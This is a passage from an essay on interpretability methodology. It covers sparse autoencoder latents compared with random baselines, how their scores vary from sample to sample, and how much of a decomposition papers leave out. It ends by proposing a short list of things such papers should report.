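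Chess separates trained from untrained models more clearly because the correct board position is known. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which Karvonen and colleagues used SAE latents to reconstruct the board from a model trained on lists of moves. The score was 0.85 for the trained model and 0.01 for an untrained copy.

### Readable latents in untrained networks

An untrained network can also give readable latents on ordinary text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. In the larger randomized models, the latents' descriptions predicted their activity about as well as in the trained models. These prediction scores fell to near chance only when every occurrence of a word received a new random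 vector.

A latent can fire on a particular word, such as "river", even in a random network, because the word enters as the same vector each time and the random layers preserve enough of that vector. The label "the word river" is then correct, but it describes the text rather than anything the network has learned.

Heap and colleagues found that latents in later layers of trained models respond to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract features, while those in random models still respond to only one or a few. The average score does not reflect this difference. Gerasimov and colleagues likewise got high description scores from a random GPT-2, although few of its latents recurred when they retrained the SAE.

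### Scores that depend on the sample

A latent's score also depends on which model describes it and from which examples. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. Together, these choices affected scores more than the SAE's design did, on all four scoring methods and both models tested. When descriptions were scored on how well they predict activation strength on each token in Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE's design for less than 7%.

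The rankings should depend somewhat on the choice of text, because a latent for prose may not activate on computer code. But they also changed when van der Ben and colleagues drew new examples from the same collection. For three of the four methods, the ten best latents from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict, or less. The descriptions stayed similar, so reading them wouldn't have revealed that the rankings had changed.

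Averages over many latents were much steadier. Korznikov and colleagues' comparison of 0.87 with 0.90 is therefore safer evidence than a display of the "most interpretable" latents, although it comes from a single run. The study by van der Ben and colleagues tests only whether scores are repeatable, and a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. For example, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) constructed a perfect dictionary for synthetic data, with the true feature directions and exact weights. Shi and colleagues report that one established benchmark ranked this dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

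### Waves that looked like migrations

Population geneticists had a similar problem with principal components. From the 1970s, they mapped the leading components of human genetic data and interpreted the gradients as traces of ancient migrations. In 2008, John Novembre and Matthew Stephens showed that such patterns also arise when genetic similarity simply falls with distance. *Sines of expansion* (2008), a blog post about their paper, explains that the components of such data are sines and cosines. For populations evenly spaced along a line, the first component is roughly half a wave, high at one end and low at the other, as a migration might produce. According to the post, this makes the maps poor evidence for the migrations but doesn't disprove them. Comparing the data with pure noise wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because pure noise has no such waves. The comparison needs data with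 the same spatial correlation but no migration.

### Three tests of a story

**Predict held-out cases from the named terms.** Someone who sees only the printed terms should be able to predict how a neuron or latent responds to new inputs. Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts and predict its activation on an image x as

s(x) = w₁P(c₁ | x) + w₂P(c₂ | x) + …

where P(c | x) is the probability that the image contains concept c. They fit the weights on one set of images and test them on another, and a different model judges the concepts in the test, so that the two are less likely to share a misunderstanding. When they replaced a neuron's activation with the prediction, their descriptions scored more than three times as high as earlier ones. The new cases should include weak activations and near misses. For the "Einstein" latent, good near misses would be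 texts about Planck and Edison.

A random dictionary used as a control should have the same size and number of active terms as the real one, and go through the same labelling and selection of examples. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect the effects of fine-tuning. The signal was just as strong with a random dictionary, at 16.4 standard deviations compared with 15.9 with the SAE. The paper kept the detection result but no longer treats it as evidence about SAE features. It tried only one random dictionary, and trying several would show how much the result varies between them.

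A learned dictionary can also outperform a random one. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) specified in advance that its claim would stand only if the SAE significantly beat a random dictionary on at least 12 of 16 comparisons. The SAE met that requirement, and on additional biomedical tasks it led by 0.10 to 0.13 on a scale where 1 means the right match always ranks first. The random dictionary was not a perfectly matched control, because 11% of its latents never fired on the texts used to set their threshold.

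To check whether the next terms would change a label, a second person can label a longer list without seeing the first label. A change from "science" to "physics" matters little, but a change from "snow" to "snow and dogs" shows that the shorter list hid part of the meaning. A label may also be unreliable if the terms just before and after the cut have nearly equal weights. In the Einstein decomposition, a list of four terms ends with "German", but a slight change in the weights could make it end with "electricity".

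This test can find only what the dictionary's words can describe. The CLIP component that responded to butterflies on clothing was labeled "butterfly", and a longer list would not have corrected the label because none of the fitted words referred to clothing. Predicting the component's response to butterflies in a meadow, then checking the prediction, might have corrected it.

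## What papers report about omitted terms

The table compares the main figures that papers report for each case. A dash means that there is no short printed list to count.

| Case | Terms fitted | Terms displayed | Share reported | Share of what | Given for | Remainder tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein latent | about 4 on average | 6 (3 in the abstract) | 55% | variance of decoder directions | average | no |
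| CLIP neuron | 128 texts | 4 | 48% | variance of the neuron's effect, before the fit to texts | average | only by dropping it |
| CLIP image | 5–20 | 7 | cosine and accuracy | no single whole | average | only by dropping it |
| Steering vector, purpose-built dictionary | 9–14 | 2–7 | cosine 0.96 (at most 92%) | squared length | average | no |
| Concept vector in J-space | 16 | – | 6–7% | variance of the concept vector | median | yes |
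| Qwen-2.5-7B activation | 64 | – | 99.96% | total variance | average | yes |
| Gemma 2 9B activation | about 60 | – | 78% | total variance | average | yes |
| Attribution graph, 18L | 88 per token | a few groups | 61% | path influence on the output | one full graph | no |
| Agreement circuit | 86 nodes | 86 nodes | 21% | preference for the right verb | the displayed circuit | yes |

In the table, only the agreement circuit has a score for the same terms that readers see. The attribution graph's score is for a particular prompt, but it applies to the graph before pruning and drawing. *SelectTTRL*, which is not in the table, gives a breakdown for the same direction it interprets.

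Most researchers who tested the omitted terms were studying what a decomposition misses, while those whose main result was a readable list of leading terms usually tested that list instead.

Papers that use SAEs as a tool may give only one score. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an explained variance of 0.9978 on test images and concludes that the sparse representation preserves most of the information in the activations. That may be true, but the Qwen SAE scored higher and still missed a third of the content. Reporting how much of the variance lies along the first few directions would rule out the same problem here. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) gives the fraction of variance unexplained, cosine similarity and number of active latents for held-out images in an appendix. Readers can use these figures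 to compare dictionaries, but not to judge the description of any one image.

### Percentages of different things

It would be a mistake to rank the cases by the "share reported" column. Shi and colleagues list three quantities that researchers have used to describe how much remains unexplained:

- An SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance of activations unexplained.
- In the graph for 18L, 39% of the influence on the output passed through error nodes.
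- For Claude 3.5 Haiku, about three quarters of the prompts that researchers tried had no satisfying explanation.

The first figure is a share of squared distance at one layer, averaged over many texts. The second is a share of weighted paths for one prompt, and it depends on how long the paths are. The third is a share of prompts, so it depends on which prompts the researchers tried and what they considered satisfactory. Shi and colleagues therefore warn that the three can't be compared.

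A perfect dictionary, with no reconstruction error, would eliminate both the unexplained variance and the influence of error nodes. But prompts like the one about "Aunt Sally" would still lack a satisfying explanation, because the graphs hold attention patterns fixed.

Loss recovered has a similar problem, because it depends on whether the reference is zero or mean ablation. According to Shi and colleagues, the SAEBench benchmark uses zero, while Makelov and colleagues argue for the mean. The two versions have a simple relation. If "unrecovered" is one minus the loss recovered, then

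unrecovered (mean) / unrecovered (zero) = (L_zero − L_original) / (L_mean − L_original)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the SAE, so one factor converts the scores of every SAE at the same place in the same model, tested on the same text. The factor is about 1.5 for both the smallest and the largest of Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs. Readers can do the conversion themselves if a paper reports the raw losses under both references.

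### What researchers have counted

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten interpretability papers for a related omission. They looked for identification assumptions, the conditions under which an experiment supports a causal claim. For example, suppose changing one component changes a model's answer. Concluding that the component normally produces the answer requires assuming that the change didn't activate a usually dormant pathway.

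One person coded each paper on four questions, with these results:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and name its basis? | 0 did both, 2 made an explicit claim without a basis, 8 only implied one |
| Does the main text state the assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 in part, 4 not at all |
| Does the paper test them? | 0 fully, 3 in part, 7 not at all |
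| Does it use a score such as faithfulness as causal support without stating the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 in part, 2 no |

Both papers that avoided the last fault were written mainly to criticise existing methods. Similarly, in the table of cases, most of the people who examined the remainder had set out to study it.

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and say that the results don't estimate how common the problem is. They also had two people code a larger set of 30 papers, but these coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. The coders found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of the 30, but they couldn't have found one without seeing the full papers. Either 19 or 26 of the papers used a score as causal support, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The coders agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions.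 The audit is therefore weak evidence about the field, though it is good evidence about the ten papers, several of which are very influential.

Lin and Liu list assumptions for SAEs, including that the dictionary captures all causally relevant features. A large residual puts that assumption in doubt, but they didn't record whether papers report the explained share. There seems to be no systematic count of how many papers omit this share, and nine rows about well-known cases can't replace one.

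*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) counted what papers report in a neighbouring field. It examined 227 papers that compare AI systems by having a language model judge their outputs. To check whether a reported difference is larger than chance would produce, a reader needs at least the name of the judge and the number of test items. Only 146 of the papers (64%) gave both. According to the paper, these omissions do not show that the conclusions are wrong. A person also coded 30 papers without seeing the automated answers. The two codings differed for only one paper on whether the evaluation had been repeated.

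A count of how many papers on sparse decompositions report omitted terms would have to cover full papers, because someone who read only abstracts could easily miss figures like those in the appendix on concept hierarchies. The codebook in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) is a good model for this. Its coders read the main text, the appendices and any linked material, and give the lower score when the evidence is unclear.

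### Proposals for checking interpretability research

Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and, if so, what supports it. In the main text, authors would number the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. Lin and Liu suggest adding this to existing conference checklists. The checklist in Korznikov and colleagues' paper, for instance, has a question about error bars, with guidelines for naming the source of variation and saying whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. A question about omitted terms could be equally short, such as "What quantity do the displayed terms explain, and what share of it?"

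*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public platform where researchers can post replications, criticisms and negative results at any time. Guidelines would develop from these discussions, and a tracking system would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. The paper's main example is a pair of peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. A third study later found that both were partly right but that their methods had made the two impossible to compare.

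Lan and colleagues' guideline for sparse decompositions is to check how often a latent fires when its concept is present. This check would catch a latent that misses some cases, but not a list of terms that covers only a small part of a vector. They also cite a precedent from biology, the MIAME standard, which specifies the minimum a paper must report about an experiment measuring gene activity. They want interpretability guidelines to be similarly minimal.

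*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) proposes that an evaluator run a study's code and complete a checklist, because reading the code alone misses some failures. One item on the checklist is whether tests confirm the supposed function of every component in a circuit. This is a demanding check on the components included, but a circuit could pass it while leaving out most of what produces the behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common framework for evaluating interpretability claims on five dimensions.

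### A separate node for what the graph leaves out

Some papers report their omissions in detail. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) build attribution graphs for FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image model. Each graph explains the pre-activation of one latent. Tracing the causes of every earlier latent would take too long, so they trace at most 1,000 per graph.

Latents that were found but not traced go into "truncation-error" nodes, separate from the nodes for reconstruction error. Separating them is useful because a large truncation error means that tracing stopped too early, while a large reconstruction error means that better transcoders are needed. Pruning never removes either kind of node, so it can't hide how large the errors are.

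Before any cuts, the contributions add up exactly to the pre-activation, apart from a constant. Mazur and colleagues can therefore say where all of it went, on average, in 86 pruned graphs:

| Source of the target's input | Text latents | Image latents |
|---|---|---|
| Named latents | 84.1% | 46.1% |
| Both kinds of error node | 3.5% | 30.1% |
| The model's input | 5.9% | 11.9% |
| Contributions below the minimum size | 0.7% | 7.5% |
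| Removed by pruning | 5.8% | 4.4% |

One paper concludes that a graph for an image latent accounts for roughly half of the latent's input. Few papers say this so plainly, but the breakdown has three weaknesses. It combines the two kinds of error node, which the method keeps separate. It gives averages rather than figures for the graphs in the case studies. Like a completeness score and unlike a replacement score, it also covers only direct inputs to the target, and the named latents may themselves depend on error nodes further back.

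The same cut-off can also discard very different shares of the total in different models. Mazur and colleagues dropped contributions smaller than 0.001 in all three models they studied. For image latents, the gap between the graph and the true total averaged 8% in FLUX.1[schnell], 25% in FLUX.1[dev] and 61% in SD3.5-medium. The gap is probably largest in SD3.5-medium because its totals are much smaller, typically about 2 compared with about 50 in FLUX.1[schnell].

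The case studies come from a wide search. The researchers report looking at roughly 2,000 latents, building about 150 graphs, and keeping any graph that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the test later succeeded.

### Thresholds before a simple label

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) set requirements for accepting a simple description of a latent's effect. They removed one SAE latent at a time from Gemma 2 2B in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the model's output scores changed. One direction would describe the latent's effect if the changes always pointed the same way, and two would be enough if the changes lay in a plane.

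To describe the effects with k directions, Hoang and colleagues require, among other things, that

- the first k components explain at least 90% of the variation in direction
- the k-th component explains a minimum share itself, which is 8% for two directions and 5% for three
- the next component is at most 60% as large as the k-th.

Suppose four components explain 50%, 45%, 3% and 2%. The first two explain 95% together, and the third is only 7% as large as the second, so two directions are a good description. If the shares are instead 35%, 30%, 25% and 10%, the first two explain only 65%, and the third is 83% as large as the second, so stopping at two would be arbitrary. The third requirement is useful because the total alone doesn't show whether the cut falls at a natural stopping point or in the middle of a gradual decline.

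Hoang and colleagues found that few latents had simple effects. Of the 10,632 latents that related to a city's country and had enough data, 25 had effects along one consistent direction. Another 14% to 36%, depending on the type of SAE, received some other low-dimensional label, a few of them under looser rules. Of 239 latents for tasks such as copying a word from the prompt, three had effects along a single direction and three had some other low-dimensional description. The paper reports the rest as unresolved or undefined instead of giving them the nearest simple label.

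The paper describes the thresholds as reporting rules, not universal constants, and different values would change the counts. The comparison also leaves out the SAE's residual. Both runs use the reconstruction, one with the latent and one without it, so that reconstruction error doesn't affect the difference. But the latent's effect could differ in the original model, where the residual is present. A separate test of whole groups of latents added the residual back.

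### A short reporting list

Five additions would fix most of the gaps in the table of cases:

1. **The share for the example shown.** Besides any average, give the share that the displayed terms explain of this particular vector, and say what it is a share of.
2. **A curve over k.** Plot the explained share from one term to well beyond the number fitted, and mark both the fit and the display on it.
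3. **A chance baseline.** Repeat the fit after randomly rotating the whole dictionary, and draw the result on the same plot.
4. **The next few terms.** List the first three to five terms that didn't make it into the figure, with their weights.
5. **A behavioural test of the remainder.** Run the model with only the displayed terms and then with only the remainder, each at its natural length.

When terms overlap, the explained share depends on whether the weights are refit after terms are omitted. Suppose a vector is exactly 3a − 2b, where a and b are unit directions with a cosine of 0.8, and a figure shows only the term 3a. With the printed weight of 3, the error is longer than the vector itself, and the explained share is −18%. Refitting the weight raises the share to 58%, the most that a can explain alone. Both values are correct, so a paper should state which one it reports.

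For the third item, the minimum comparison is with a random dictionary. A comparison with principal components also shows whether the dictionary does better than a standard summary of the data. Delisle and Tan found that their SAEs, with 64 active latents, left less of the content unexplained than 64 principal components did.

The fifth item should use an output on which the remainder has a fair chance to succeed, unlike the naming test in the J-space experiments.

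A caption can hold all of this, as in this example with invented numbers: "These are four of the sixteen fitted terms. With the weights shown, they explain 31% of this vector's squared length, and all sixteen explain 52%. With a rotated dictionary, the figures are 11% and 33%. The next terms are university, violin and Switzerland. Accuracy is 40% with only these four terms and 55% with only the remainder."

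### Cost, and the case for simple pictures

The first four items require only the vector and the dictionary. Matching pursuit produces the curve as it runs, and the baseline takes a few more fits. The breakdown in *DifFRACT* only adds up numbers already in the graph. Building and testing one graph took about 40 minutes on an H100, a high-end AI chip, so the search through 150 graphs took roughly 100 hours.

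Behavioural tests take more compute. Shi and colleagues report that the SAEBench suite takes about 110 minutes per dictionary on one consumer graphics card, after two and a half hours of setup. An audit of that benchmark used 500 to 650 H100-hours for evaluation and about 84 for training dictionaries. Testing the remainder for a single figure takes much less compute, but testing it for every latent in a large dictionary would be impractical.

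A more serious objection is that exploratory work needs simple pictures. Researchers often don't know what they are looking for, and a diagram of six labelled boxes can give them an idea for an experiment that a list of 400 nodes would not. Lan and colleagues agree that a new field benefits from informal work, but they think interpretability researchers now have enough experience to start setting standards.

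Stating the missing share in a caption doesn't complicate the figure. How much testing is needed can depend on the claim. If a figure only suggests a hypothesis, the missing share and the next few terms are enough, and an author who hasn't computed the share can say so. A paper that claims its terms explain a behaviour should also test the remainder. Reporting the share matters more for closed models. Anyone can compute it for the Einstein latent, because GPT-2 and its SAEs are public, but outsiders can't compute it for a concept vector from Claude.

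Reported numbers can also mislead. A reader who saw only "6 to 7%" might dismiss the J-space result, although those terms largely determine which concept the model names. Authors might also choose the denominator or the number of terms that gives the best score. Lin and Liu acknowledge that required disclosures can turn into boilerplate, and Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. The curve and the baseline make selective reporting harder, because readers can see the result for every number of terms and compare it with chance.
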